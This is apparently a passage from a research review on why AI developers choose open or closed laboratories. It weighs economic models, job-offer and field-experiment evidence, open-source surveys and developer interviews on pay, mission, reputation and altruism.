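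An open employer might not pay less. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* distinguishes two reasons companies let their researchers take part in open science. The researchers may have a "taste" for science, which lowers the pay they will accept. Or taking part may be a "ticket of admission" that gives the company earlier access to commercially useful discoveries, in which case it may raise pay by sharing some of the gains with its staff. Companies with better researchers may also be more likely to choose openness. Comparing average pay at open and closed employers therefore can't show how much the people who work there value openness.

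### Working for an employer whose purpose one shares

Some people will accept less pay because they care about their employer's mission. Besley and Ghatak (2005) modelled such workers in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, with schools, charities and public services in mind.

In their model, an employer's project either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses her effort e, which is also the probability of success, at a personal cost of e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage and adds a bonus b if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. A worker who shares the mission gets a personal benefit θ from success as well as the bonus, so she chooses

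e = b + θ

Money and shared purpose are substitutes here, and an employer with committed staff can save on bonuses. If the worker has no good offers elsewhere, and the employer values success more than she does, the employer's best choice is

b = (π − θ) / 2

When π = 0.6, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.2 works harder for a smaller bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time.

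When other companies pay more, mission-driven employers must offer larger bonuses too, though their committed staff still accept a discount equal to θ. If the employer would have to offer the money-motivated worker 0.5 to keep him, it can keep the committed one for 0.3.

Besley and Ghatak use "mission" to mean anything about a project that makes people value its success beyond the money they earn from it. A for-profit employer can have one, and their example is the cosmetics company The Body Shop, with its stand against animal testing. So a laboratory that keeps its models private for safety can have a mission just as much as one that releases everything. Researchers who think released weights are dangerous may take a pay cut to work at the private laboratory.

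Suppose Hana gets a benefit of 0.2 from success at a closed laboratory with a safety mission and 0.05 from success at an open one, while the reverse is true for Ivan. If each works where they prefer, each gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. If they swap places, each laboratory has to offer a bonus of 0.275, and the success rate falls to 32.5%. The only stable arrangement in the model is for each worker to join an employer whose mission they share. The staff of the two laboratories are then equally committed but disagree about whether openness is a good idea.

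An employer can also adjust its mission to suit its staff. In one of Besley and Ghatak's examples, the employer and the worker can agree on the mission in advance, and the best choice is halfway between their preferences. Partial openness could be a similar compromise, in which a laboratory publishes some of its research to keep its scientists happy but withholds its models' weights.

The agreement is harder to reach if the employer can change the mission after hiring people. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees could help prevent such "mission drift". If the mission changes, staff who believed in the old one put in less effort until the employer replaces them with people who believe in the new one.

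Committed staff can also restrain an employer. Before subtracting the fixed wage, the employer's expected payoff is (π + θ)²/4. Suppose a more commercial policy would raise π from 0.6 to 0.65 but cut the staff's θ from 0.2 to 0.1. The payoff would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14, so the employer would reject the policy. If the staff cared only about money, the payoff would rise from 0.09 to about 0.106 and the employer would adopt it. In this way, ordinary researchers' motives could affect a laboratory's conduct even if the researchers had no say in its decisions.

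Besley and Ghatak assume that employers know exactly which mission each worker believes in, but a job applicant can easily claim to care about safety. They also assume that every employer has the same technology, but a researcher who wants open AI might join a closed laboratory with far more computing power because she thinks she can achieve more there. Commitment to a mission makes people work harder at it, so if the mission is to build the best open model in the world, the extra effort may all go into making the model more capable.

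### Why companies release their work

Companies can also have commercial reasons for releasing their work. According to Lerner and Tirole, a company gains from releasing its software only if the release increases its profit on a complementary product or service by more than the profit it gives up on the software. A complementary product or service is one that people want more of when the software is free.

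Suppose two AI companies would each earn an extra $200 million a year from renting out computers if they released their models. The leader makes $500 million from selling access to its model, so it would lose $300 million by releasing it. The other company makes only $50 million, so it would gain $150 million. Lerner and Tirole accordingly expect companies to be most tempted to release their models when they are too small to compete or are falling behind the leader. If the second company caught up, it would have a reason to close its models again, even if nobody there had changed their mind about openness.

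The complement can be a service, a physical asset or hardware. When Lerner and Tirole wrote, Hewlett-Packard had released code in the hope of selling related services, and Red Hat sold support for Linux. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach its own inaccessible ore and profits even if competitors copy the technique. Nvidia's open models fit the pattern because people need chips to run them and Nvidia sells chips, though that alone doesn't show why Nvidia released them.

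A company may also give away a product to weaken a rival that sells it. Other companies can then benefit from the free product without paying for it, so Lerner and Tirole expect companies to spend little on open projects unless they can organise a group to share the cost.

In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Osborne looked for these motives in 43 cases where an organisation, usually a company, gave an AI software project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The donors ranged from start-ups to IBM, Samsung and Tencent. In most cases the software was already open, so the donors were giving up control over it. Osborne read the donors' proposals and announcements, received questionnaire replies from 16 projects, and interviewed ten project maintainers and two people from the foundation.

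All 16 respondents rated attracting new contributors as an important reason. Wider adoption was important to 88%, the foundation's support services to 87%, a move to shared governance to 81%, and the company's reputation to 75%. Fewer rated faster development (69%) or influence over industry standards (63%) as important. One developer described the expectation that "we're going to benefit from a community helping us achieve our own goals". Another said giving up control might help because companies prefer not to contribute to a project owned by a possible competitor.

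The best-known donation was Meta's transfer of PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, in 2022. A developer on another project thought Meta donated it "to destroy TensorFlow", Google's competing set of tools. Others thought Meta wanted PyTorch to become the standard or hoped other companies would help pay for it. These are outsiders' guesses, since nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire. But Meta's public statements about its models suggest self-interest. When it released Llama 2 in 2023, its president of global affairs wrote that "Openness isn't altruism".

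Developers had driven the decision in 38% of the replies, and managers had made it in 44%. The developers' reasons were mixed, as Lerner and Tirole would expect. One wanted to give something back to the open-source projects he relied on. Another dreamed of having a big project with thousands of admirers and thought the foundation's name would give it credibility. A third was leaving his company and donated the project, his "baby", so that it would survive without him.

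Osborne's evidence is better for showing the range of reasons than for ranking them. There were only sixteen replies, companies may hide their real strategy, and Osborne was a contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, although the study's funding came from elsewhere. The donations were also of software tools, not AI models. Osborne thinks reputation, adoption, lower costs and standards probably matter for model releases too, but shared governance was specific to the donations.

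Companies don't always get the outside help they hope for. Osborne cites an analysis that found no overall increase in activity on PyTorch after the transfer. Chip makers contributed more, but Meta contributed less. Netscape released part of its web browser's code in 1998 and received only about two dozen postings from outside developers in the first year. Lerner and Tirole put this down mainly to the code's parts being so interwoven that outsiders couldn't work on one without understanding the rest. Outsiders also doubted that Netscape was committed to openness.

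### Why taking part doesn't reveal a motive

Openness can attract both people who want to benefit the public and people who want to be noticed, and a chip company may welcome both because it wants to sell more chips. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are mainly altruistic and 80 mainly want a reputation. If 80% of the altruists but only 40% of the reputation-seekers choose open work, the open group contains 16 altruists and 32 reputation-seekers. Two-thirds of the group mainly want a reputation, even though altruists are twice as likely to choose open work.

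Watching how people respond when conditions change would reveal more about their motives. If a laboratory kept releasing everything but stopped crediting individuals, the reputation-seekers would have less reason to stay, while the altruists would have about as much as before. If it kept crediting individuals but stopped releasing its models, the altruists who had joined because it was open would be more likely to leave. Many people would still be hard to classify, because someone can want both to do good and to get credit for it.

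## Experiments and job-offer studies on openness, pay and who joins

In a few studies, researchers changed the terms of a job or contest at random, or compared several offers to the same person. These methods give stronger evidence of how openness and pay affect who joins than a simple comparison of workers does. The subjects were programmers in an online contest, young scientists looking for work, and rural health workers in Uganda and Zambia. None of the studies looked at AI laboratories, so applying their results to AI takes some extra assumptions.

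### Sharing code during a contest

For *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. The task was to write a program that analyses gene sequences quickly and accurately, for researchers at Harvard Medical School. After 733 people had signed up, Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by past results, took them three at a time from the top, and split each trio at random, one person to each of three groups.

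In one group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. In another, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. A mixed group kept its code private for a week and then shared everything.

| | Shared at the end | Shared from week two | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 (19%) | 43 (18%) | 33 (14%) |
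| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Continuous sharing seems to have reduced effort. Participants submitted an average of three programs each under continuous sharing, compared with about seven when code stayed private until the end. (Boudreau and Lakhani give the first average as 3.9, but 99 programs from 33 people is three each.) Participants also reported working fewer hours under continuous sharing, 10.0 compared with 14.1, though only 60% of participants answered that question.

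Even so, the best work came from the group that shared throughout. Nearly everyone who took part in that group read other people's code, about 34 programs each, and they converged on the approaches that were doing well. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that sharing always gives better results. When the best approach isn't obvious, the variety that people produce by working separately might be more useful.

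The drop in entry from 19% to 14% is the result most directly relevant to who takes part, but it is less certain than the drop in effort. Boudreau and Lakhani call it significant and report that adjusting for skill makes the estimate more precise. But a simple comparison of 46 people out of 245 with 33 out of 244 gives a 95% confidence interval from 12 percentage points less entry under continuous sharing to one point more.

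They also compared entrants' skill, age, industry, technical interests and stated reasons for using the site, and found no sign that different kinds of people had entered. They therefore attribute the results to incentives rather than selection. But the groups were too small to rule out such differences. Even if 50% of the 46 entrants in one group and only 30% of the 33 in the other had come mainly for the money, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

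The experiment could detect little selection anyway, because everyone answered the same advertisement before knowing which rules they would get. It couldn't pick up people whom a promise of openness would have attracted. In the group that shared throughout, half of the money also went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. This cut the weekly first prize from $500 to $250, which might by itself have put some people off.

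Under Lerner and Tirole's reputation argument, visible work should attract people, but here it apparently didn't. One reason may be that TopCoder displayed scores and rankings under both sets of rules, so programmers could build a reputation without showing their code. Showing it mostly helped their rivals.

The contest compared sharing code throughout, which is like how the Marin project works, with sharing it at the end, which is more like training a model in private and then releasing it. Both are open approaches, and no group kept its code secret for good, so the results can't show who would prefer a closed laboratory.

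### What scientists give up in order to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern examined how openness relates to pay in real job offers. According to *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes by the economist Williams (2015), Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a PhD at a leading university or medical centre. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, making 164 offers in all. Stern recorded the salary in each offer, whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their existing research.

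It matters that he compared offers to the same person, because employers that allow publishing may also hire better researchers, who earn more anyway. In this invented example, two scientists each have two offers:

| Scientist | Job that allows publishing | Job that doesn't | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara, in great demand | $100,000 | $120,000 | The job that allows publishing |
| Jun, in less demand | $75,000 | $90,000 | The job that doesn't |

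Employers that allow publishing offered both Kara and Jun about 17% less than employers that don't, but someone who saw only the jobs they took would conclude that publishing jobs pay $10,000 more.

Stern found much the same pattern. Employers that favoured open science seemed to pay slightly more when he compared offers across different people, though the difference was indistinguishable from zero, but they paid less when he compared offers to the same person. Williams puts this discount at 20% with further controls, though the estimate of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary converts to about 17%. The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs, so it doesn't just reflect lower pay at universities.

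This method controls for differences between people but not for other differences between jobs. An employer that allows publishing may also have better colleagues or let researchers choose their own projects. Stern found that jobs with those attractions also paid less, so they could explain some of the lower pay that seems to come from being allowed to publish.

The discount also can't reveal a motive, since, as Williams points out, scientists may want to publish to help them get their next job.

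An average discount also hides the large differences Sauermann and Roach found between scientists. In the 2014 version of their study, more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates weighed industry jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid ones that didn't. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but *The Price of Silence* found junior life scientists who would give it up for no extra pay.

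*The Price of Silence* found that more able and better-trained scientists wanted more money to stop publishing. A closed employer that offered everyone the same premium would therefore find it harder to recruit the most able scientists than the rest, but it could offset this by paying them a larger premium. These were answers to hypothetical questions, though, and scientists who said they would turn down a better salary might accept it if the offer were real.

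Some evidence suggests that people also sort themselves before they have any job offers. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) compared PhD students who wanted to work in industry with those who wanted academic careers. Those who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources. If AI researchers are similar, closed laboratories with high pay and large amounts of computing power would attract people who care less about publishing. But academia and industry differ in much more than openness. A weak interest in publishing also does not imply a weak interest in safety, since some researchers think publishing AI methods is dangerous.

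### Whether better rewards put off people who want to help

Bostrom's argument is about altruism, which isn't the same as wanting to publish. Two field experiments in Africa tested whether better rewards attract people who care less about others.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied recruitment by BRAC, a large development charity, for a new job as a village health promoter in Uganda. She varied the earnings that women could expect, and measured what they thought of the job and who applied. The part about perceptions included 6,845 women, and the part about recruitment included 4,863 potential applicants.

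Higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill its vacancies. But the women took high earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those who most wanted to help others were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

Better rewards had a different result in Zambia. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government as it hired two community health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Recruitment posters in 24 randomly chosen districts promoted the chance of a career in the health service, for example as a nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other 24 promoted service to the community. The job and the entry requirements were the same in all 48 districts.

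The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results, averaging 24.8 points against 23.3. These applicants also scored slightly lower for prosociality, meaning concern for others, averaging 2.34 against 2.51. Ashraf and colleagues measured prosociality by how closely applicants identified with their community and whether they expected to stay there. Ashraf and colleagues describe the career applicants as less prosocial, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

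Among the people who got the job, the difference in prosociality disappeared, with both groups averaging 2.55. Recruits from the career districts still had better exam results. They made 29% more household visits over 18 months and were no more likely to leave. In the communities they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

Ashraf and colleagues could attribute this to selection because they removed the difference in incentives after hiring. All recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities. To check that this had worked, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards describing possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more beans on career opportunities than the other recruits did. When they repeated the exercise after training, the two groups' answers were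 about the same.

The measured traits that best predicted performance explained only 44% of the gap in visits. The career posters attracted people who were better at the job in ways that exam results and questionnaires mostly missed. A survey that found no difference in motive between open and closed AI developers could miss just as much about them.

### Why Uganda and Zambia came out differently

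People may have had different reasons to be suspicious of a high reward in the two jobs. The Ugandan job combined health promotion with sales, so good earnings could suggest that it was mainly a sales job. The Zambian posters didn't mention a salary, and they promoted careers in medicine, which people who want to help the sick might want anyway. Recruits from the two sets of Zambian districts also had similar expectations about pay when they arrived.

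How the Zambian panels chose among applicants also mattered. They gave the most weight to exam results, and the best-qualified applicants were about equally prosocial in both sets of districts. Ashraf and colleagues calculate that if the panels had picked at random, recruits in the career districts would typically have scored 2.46 for prosociality, against 2.54 in the other districts.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which able people have better alternatives, so they apply for a job in a remote village only if they badly want to help. In a simplified version with invented numbers, people get between 0 and 10 points of satisfaction from helping others, spread evenly across that range. They add this to the value of the health job's pay and career prospects. Another job would be worth 10 points to a person of modest ability and 20 to an able person. Each applies if the health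 job is worth more.

| Value of pay and career | Modest applicants | Able applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | Those with satisfaction above 2 (average 6) | None |
| 12 points | Everyone (average 5) | Those with satisfaction above 8 (average 9) |
| 25 points | Everyone (average 5) | Everyone (average 5) |

Raising the reward from 8 to 12 points makes applicants of modest ability less altruistic on average, but it also attracts able people who care a great deal about helping. A panel that hires on ability therefore gets altruistic people too. At 25 points, able people apply even if they don't care about helping, so hiring on ability no longer selects for altruism.

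Ashraf and colleagues cite a study by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi in which higher salaries for government jobs attracted better-qualified applicants who were just as prosocial. So higher pay doesn't always put altruistic people off. But the Ugandan and Zambian experiments differed in many ways, and neither tested these explanations against each other.

### What would have to hold for AI

A frontier laboratory that pays more than almost every other employer looks more like the last row of the table than like the Zambian health service. Able applicants can find its jobs attractive without caring about the public, so the Zambian result is weak support for the idea that high pay does no harm. An open laboratory or a non-profit that pays somewhat less than its rivals is closer to the middle row, so its most able applicants might well be the most committed.

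The Ugandan result would apply to AI researchers if they also take high pay as a sign of an employer's goals. They might see a very large salary as evidence that a company cares more about profit than about the public. But if the laboratory is known for its safety work, they might conclude that it is serious about hiring the best people for that work. Deserranno's result depends on what applicants believed about one particular job, so it gives little guidance on which conclusion AI researchers would draw.

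Even a clear finding about altruism would leave its effect on outcomes uncertain. In Zambia, more household visits were good for children, and more able health workers did more good. In AI, a more able and committed researcher might improve safety or speed up the rest of AI development.

Stern's 20% figure for publishing does not automatically apply to open-weight laboratories, because a published paper names its authors and released weights may not. If scientists mainly want recognition, they might give up a lot of salary to publish but none to have their employer release weights.

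### An experiment that would test openness in AI

None of these studies asked AI researchers to choose between an open laboratory and a closed one. A choice experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers and engineers would choose between pairs of imaginary job offers that varied at random in pay, computing power, and the employer's mission, safety record and openness. Openness would need several levels, such as publishing papers, releasing weights, and working in public from the start. Individual credit would have to vary separately from openness.

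In a standard analysis, each feature shifts the logarithm of the odds that someone picks an offer:

log odds of choosing A over B = b₁ × (difference in openness) + b₂ × (difference in pay) + other differences

Openness is then worth b₁/b₂ in pay. If released weights add 0.4 to the log odds and each extra $100,000 of pay adds 0.5, the average respondent values released weights at $80,000 a year.

To learn whom openness attracts, the experimenters would measure each person's attitude to risk before showing any offers, for example by asking whether they would delay a release over an unresolved safety problem. Suppose openness is worth $120,000 to the cautious half and $40,000 to the rest. If the closed job paid $80,000 more, the typical cautious researcher would choose the open job and the typical less cautious one would choose the closed job. If both groups valued openness equally, it would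 do little to sort people by caution, even if everyone valued it highly.

Imaginary offers have the same weakness as the surveys of scientists, so a field experiment would be more convincing. An organisation with both open and private projects could copy the Zambian design. It would send one group of potential applicants an advertisement that stressed its open research, and another group one that stressed its pay and computing power. After hiring, it would assign people from both groups at random to open or private projects and record how many of them reported a safety problem that the experimenters had planted. The results might look like this:

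| Recruits attracted by | Reported the problem on an open project | Reported the problem on a private project |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | 60% | 50% |
| Pay and computing power | 50% | 40% |

In these invented results, working openly raises reporting by 10 percentage points whoever the recruits are (the incentive effect), and recruiting with openness raises it by another 10 points whatever the project (the selection effect). A simple survey of open and closed developers can't measure the 50% in the top right.

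The organisation would have to tell applicants that they might end up on either kind of project, and some of those who care most about openness would probably not apply. The experiment would also need many recruits, because with 100 people in each of the four cells, a true selection effect of 10 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. It would cover only ordinary staff, since companies are unlikely to randomly choose the executives who decide whether to release a model.

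## What developers say about their motives

Linåker and colleagues asked 17 developers of open language models why they work on open AI. Researchers have also run much larger surveys of people who write open-source software, though not specifically AI. The evidence on staff at closed laboratories is thinner and comes mostly from open letters and informal interviews.

### Interviews with developers of open models

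Linåker and colleagues searched Hugging Face for text-generating models from families with more than 100 adaptations, and narrowed the list to the 250 most downloaded. From these they picked projects that had a lot of activity, came from different kinds of organisation, and had developers willing to talk. Six of their 17 interviewees came from these projects. The list had no community-driven projects, so they found the other 11 interviewees through projects they knew from their own work in the field.

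Linåker and colleagues sorted the motives they heard in interviews into social, economic and technological ones. The social motives include winning recognition from peers and enjoying a hobby, so "social" doesn't mean altruistic.

Many of the social motives concerned access to AI. The team at AI Singapore, a research programme at the National University of Singapore, regard their models as public infrastructure and don't want a single company or country to capture the benefits. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, began building its own dataset because African universities couldn't afford the existing ones. Over 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project covering 101 languages. One of its organisers said speakers of neglected languages were especially keen because they had seen their languages left out of other models. These contributors were helping others, but they would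 also get a model they could use themselves.

Some developers felt an obligation to the public. A developer at the National Library of Norway said that the government pays for the library's work, so the library should release whatever it is allowed to. A developer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS made the same point about Teuken, a model trained with 800,000 hours of publicly funded computing time.

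The economic motives included publicity, recruitment and competition with larger companies. A developer at Ant Group said companies contribute to open projects hoping the next release will mention them. Meta's interviewee talked about getting Llama onto phones, augmented-reality glasses and medical devices. Open work can also help individuals' careers, and someone from Masakhane pointed out that academics get more citations if others can use what they make.

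An interviewee from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute, said openness helps it recruit top researchers who might otherwise go to industry. This is the study's clearest evidence that openness affects who joins, but it is an employer's impression, and the recruits might want to help the public, publish, or get recognition for their work.

The technological motives were mostly about doing better science. EleutherAI, BigScience and the German-led OpenGPT-X project set out to reproduce models that OpenAI had built, and developers at Hugging Face wanted to prove that small models can compete with large ones. Others wanted shared tools. BAAI's interviewee said the institute couldn't build a test for every use of its models, so it relied on tests that others had published.

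The reasons differ somewhat between kinds of organisation:

| Kind of project | Examples | Reasons that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Meta, Ant Group, Hugging Face | Getting models into more products, publicity, showing what small models can do |
| Public and research institutes | National Library of Norway, Fraunhofer IAIS, AI Singapore, BAAI | Giving something back to taxpayers, helping regional industry, recruiting researchers |
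| Volunteer projects | Masakhane, Aya, BigScience | Including neglected languages, learning skills, teaching others |

But the same person can have several of these motives. The Fraunhofer developer, for example, would be hard to classify as either an altruist or a careerist. He said he and his supervisor proposed OpenGPT-X out of scientific interest. He also felt the public should get something for its money, and he thought Europe needed open models because it had no AI companies as large as those in the United States and China.

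An AI Singapore interviewee said that many of the programme's partners do far more work than their contracts require because they want to do something good for the region. Extra unpaid work is a better sign of commitment than a statement, but the interviewee's account of the partners' motives is second-hand.

Linåker and colleagues didn't interview a comparison group from closed projects, so their study can't show that open developers have better motives than closed ones. Someone at a closed laboratory might also mention curiosity, recognition and a wish to help people. The study also didn't measure how common each motive is, so the number of examples under a heading is weak evidence of how many developers share that motive.

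Linåker and colleagues interviewed only one person from most projects, which makes it hard to separate that person's views from those of the project. They also chose mature projects, so they would have missed people who joined a failed project and left. They acknowledge that interviewees may have presented themselves favorably. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which built one of the models in the study and coordinated BigScience.

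Linåker and colleagues call it striking that responsible AI and safety hardly came up in their interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing. This is some evidence against the idea that open projects mainly attract people who want to make AI safe. It isn't strong evidence that open developers don't care about safety, because the interviews focused on how people collaborate, why they take part and how they make decisions. A developer could worry about misuse but join for other reasons. Lambert mentions safety as a benefit of openness, so at least some open developers think about it.

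### What larger surveys of programmers found

*Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005) surveyed developers on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source projects. Lakhani and Wolf emailed developers in late 2001 and early 2002, and about a third replied, for a total of 684 people from 287 projects. Each person could choose up to three reasons for contributing.

About 40% of them were paid contributors, by a fairly broad definition that included anyone whose supervisor knew they worked on the project during office hours. Only 13% received money specifically for contributing. Paid and unpaid contributors gave these reasons:

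| Reason for contributing | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| To improve programming skills | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Need the software outside work | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Believe that source code should be open | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Feel obliged to give something back | 29.6% | 26.9% |
| Need the software for work | 19.3% | 55.7% |
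| To enhance professional status | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| To enhance reputation among open-source developers | 12.0% | 9.5% |

Paid contributors were much more likely than volunteers to need the software for their jobs, and somewhat more likely to want professional status. But they were about as likely to believe in open code or to want to give something back, with no statistically significant difference on either. So a salary doesn't seem to be a good sign that someone lacks principles. However, these were mostly ordinary programming jobs, and the result might not hold for jobs that pay millions of dollars a year.

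Lakhani and Wolf also sorted people into four groups by how similar their answers were. People in two of the groups, together 52% of the sample, mainly needed the software. Another 29% mainly wanted to learn and enjoy interesting work. The remaining 19% mostly felt an obligation to the community or believed that code should be open, and about a third of this group was paid.

Of these factors, feeling creative on the project had the strongest association with hours worked. Being paid and liking the team were each about half as strongly associated with hours, and caring about reputation was about a third as strongly associated. Only 11% of people had chosen reputation among open-source developers as a reason, but those who did tended to put in more time. This gives some support to Lerner and Tirole's view that reputation matters.

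The analysis of hours mostly distinguishes people who had worked on the project in the previous week from people who hadn't. A quarter of respondents had spent no time on it that week. Lakhani and Wolf analysed the logarithm of hours, which isn't defined at zero, so they replaced each zero with 0.00005. On that scale, the gap between no hours and one hour is more than twice as large as the gap between one hour and 75 hours. The analysis also can't show whether feeling creative makes people work more or the reverse.

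Almost two decades later, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, repeated many of the questions from this survey and two others of the same period. They received 242 valid responses in the summer of 2020, 61% of them from unpaid contributors. Respondents most often said they contributed to develop their skills (93%). About 80% agreed that source code should be open, 67% wanted to improve their career opportunities, and only 28% cited payment.

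Among the ten reasons included in both Lakhani and Wolf's survey and the 2020 survey, reputation rose from tenth place to fifth and liking the team rose from seventh to third, while needing the software for work fell from third to seventh. The wish to limit the power of large software companies ranked only 16th of the 21 reasons in the 2020 survey.

It's hard to know how much of this change is real. Lakhani and Wolf asked people to pick up to three reasons, whereas Gerosa and colleagues let people agree with as many as they liked. Someone who cares a little about reputation might agree with a statement about it but not put it in her top three. Lakhani and Wolf also emailed people from lists of project members, while almost half of the 2020 responses came through a link on Twitter, where people who care about their reputation may be overrepresented. Compared with one of the other early surveys,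 reputation had fallen from third place to fifth.

The 2020 survey also shows that the form of a question can greatly change how important careers seem. Gerosa and colleagues first asked people to explain in their own words why they continued to contribute, and only 7% mentioned their career. When later shown a list of reasons, 67% agreed that they wanted better career opportunities.

Experience made a large difference to the answers people gave in their own words. These are the numbers who gave each reason for continuing:

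| Reason for continuing | 3 years' experience or less (63 people) | 15 years' experience or more (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 5 | 22 |
| Pay | 4 | 16 |
| Learning | 24 | 5 |
| Fun | 19 | 9 |
| Career | 12 | 1 |

The veterans were more altruistic and more likely to mention pay. One explanation is that people become more altruistic as they gain experience and no longer need to build a career. Another is that those who joined to advance their careers leave once they have a good job, while the altruists stay. Among the veterans, 10 recalled an altruistic reason for starting and 22 gave one for continuing, which suggests that at least some changed. But they were recalling why they had started 15 or more years earlier, and the survey didn't include people who had left.

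If an open AI project has many students and a closed laboratory has many experienced engineers, the open project could look more career-minded just because its members are younger. Researchers would need to compare the motives of people at similar stages of their careers.

### AI researchers and staff at closed laboratories

Roach and Sauermann's survey, described earlier, compared PhD students who preferred industry with those who preferred academia. An AI researcher choosing between Meta and Anthropic, or between Ai2 and OpenAI, might weigh pay, resources and publishing quite differently than those students did.

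Surveys about openness in AI research don't fill this gap, because they cover other kinds of openness. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 85–90% of machine-learning researchers supported partly or fully open policies for reviewing papers, but only 25–40% supported fully open ones, depending on the policy. In a 2013 survey, 80% preferred a fully open policy to a closed one, but that survey may not have offered a partly open option. Someone can want journals and conferences to publish their reviews and still think that releasing a powerful model's weights is reckless.

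*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll that asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split. Those who opposed a ban might value openness very highly, but they might also think that a ban wouldn't work or that governments would apply it too broadly. So their answers don't show how they weigh openness against safety, or which kind of laboratory they would rather join.

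Concern about risk is easier to document. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from any AI-related cause, so the higher figure presumably reflects the wording or differences in who answered each question. The numbers are therefore better evidence that many researchers took the risk seriously than of how large they thought it was. They also don't separate company researchers from academics.

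More recently, people inside the frontier laboratories have also expressed concern. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement Fortune (2026) reported on in July, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. In September, Fortune reported that over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a July letter with a similar aim, apparently the same document.

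The letter shows that many people at mostly closed companies are worried about risk, or at least willing to say so in public. Because the signatories chose to sign, the letter doesn't show what proportion of their colleagues agree. Signing also required less sacrifice than slowing their own work would have, particularly since their chief executives or chief scientists had signed too.

Many frontier AI researchers acknowledge the risks but carry on building, according to Qureshi's introduction to a podcast interview with someone who had held long off-the-record talks with them. Qureshi says some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and some think its development is inevitable. Others fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", or believe they are building a worthy successor to humanity.

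These motives sound different from the ones in the interviews with open developers, who talked about languages, taxpayers and reproducing results. The difference may come from how the interviews were done, so it is weak evidence that closed laboratories attract people with grander and stranger ambitions. The frontier researchers were speaking off the record about their beliefs and fears, while Linåker and colleagues were asking named projects about collaboration. Open developers might have said similar things in a private conversation about the future of humanity.

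More systematic evidence may come from AIWI, an organisation that studies how people at AI companies raise concerns. It has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about how their employers manage risk. Anonymity should make people more candid than they would be in an open letter. But AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, so its report probably won't show whether staff at the more open ones have different views.

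### Checking what people say against what they do

People may give a flattering account of their motives, or may not know their real motives. This matters for comparing open and closed developers mainly if one group exaggerates more than the other. People on open projects may exaggerate more, because they may feel that they are supposed to care about the public good.

Suppose that 30% of developers in both groups really do work mainly for the public benefit. Of the others, 40% on open projects claim to have this motive, but only 20% at closed laboratories do. The share who report the motive is then

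reported share = true share + (1 − true share) × share of the others who claim it

This comes to 58% on open projects and 44% at closed laboratories, so a survey would show a 14-percentage-point gap between two groups with identical motives.

One way to check stated motives is to see how much pay people have given up. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. Turning down an offer like that to build an open model for $500,000 would be much stronger evidence of commitment than any survey answer. Researchers would need to see people's actual offers, because someone who never had a well-paid alternative hasn't given anything up but might be just as committed. The check therefore works best for people with similar offers.

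The pay someone gives up to take a job shows how strongly they prefer it but not why, as in Stern's study of job offers. The tasks people choose could reveal more about their reasons. If Lerner and Tirole are right, people who want a reputation will avoid work that nobody notices. Researchers could ask developers about their motives when they join, then offer all of them a tedious safety task with no public credit, such as checking thousands of a model's answers for dangerous advice.

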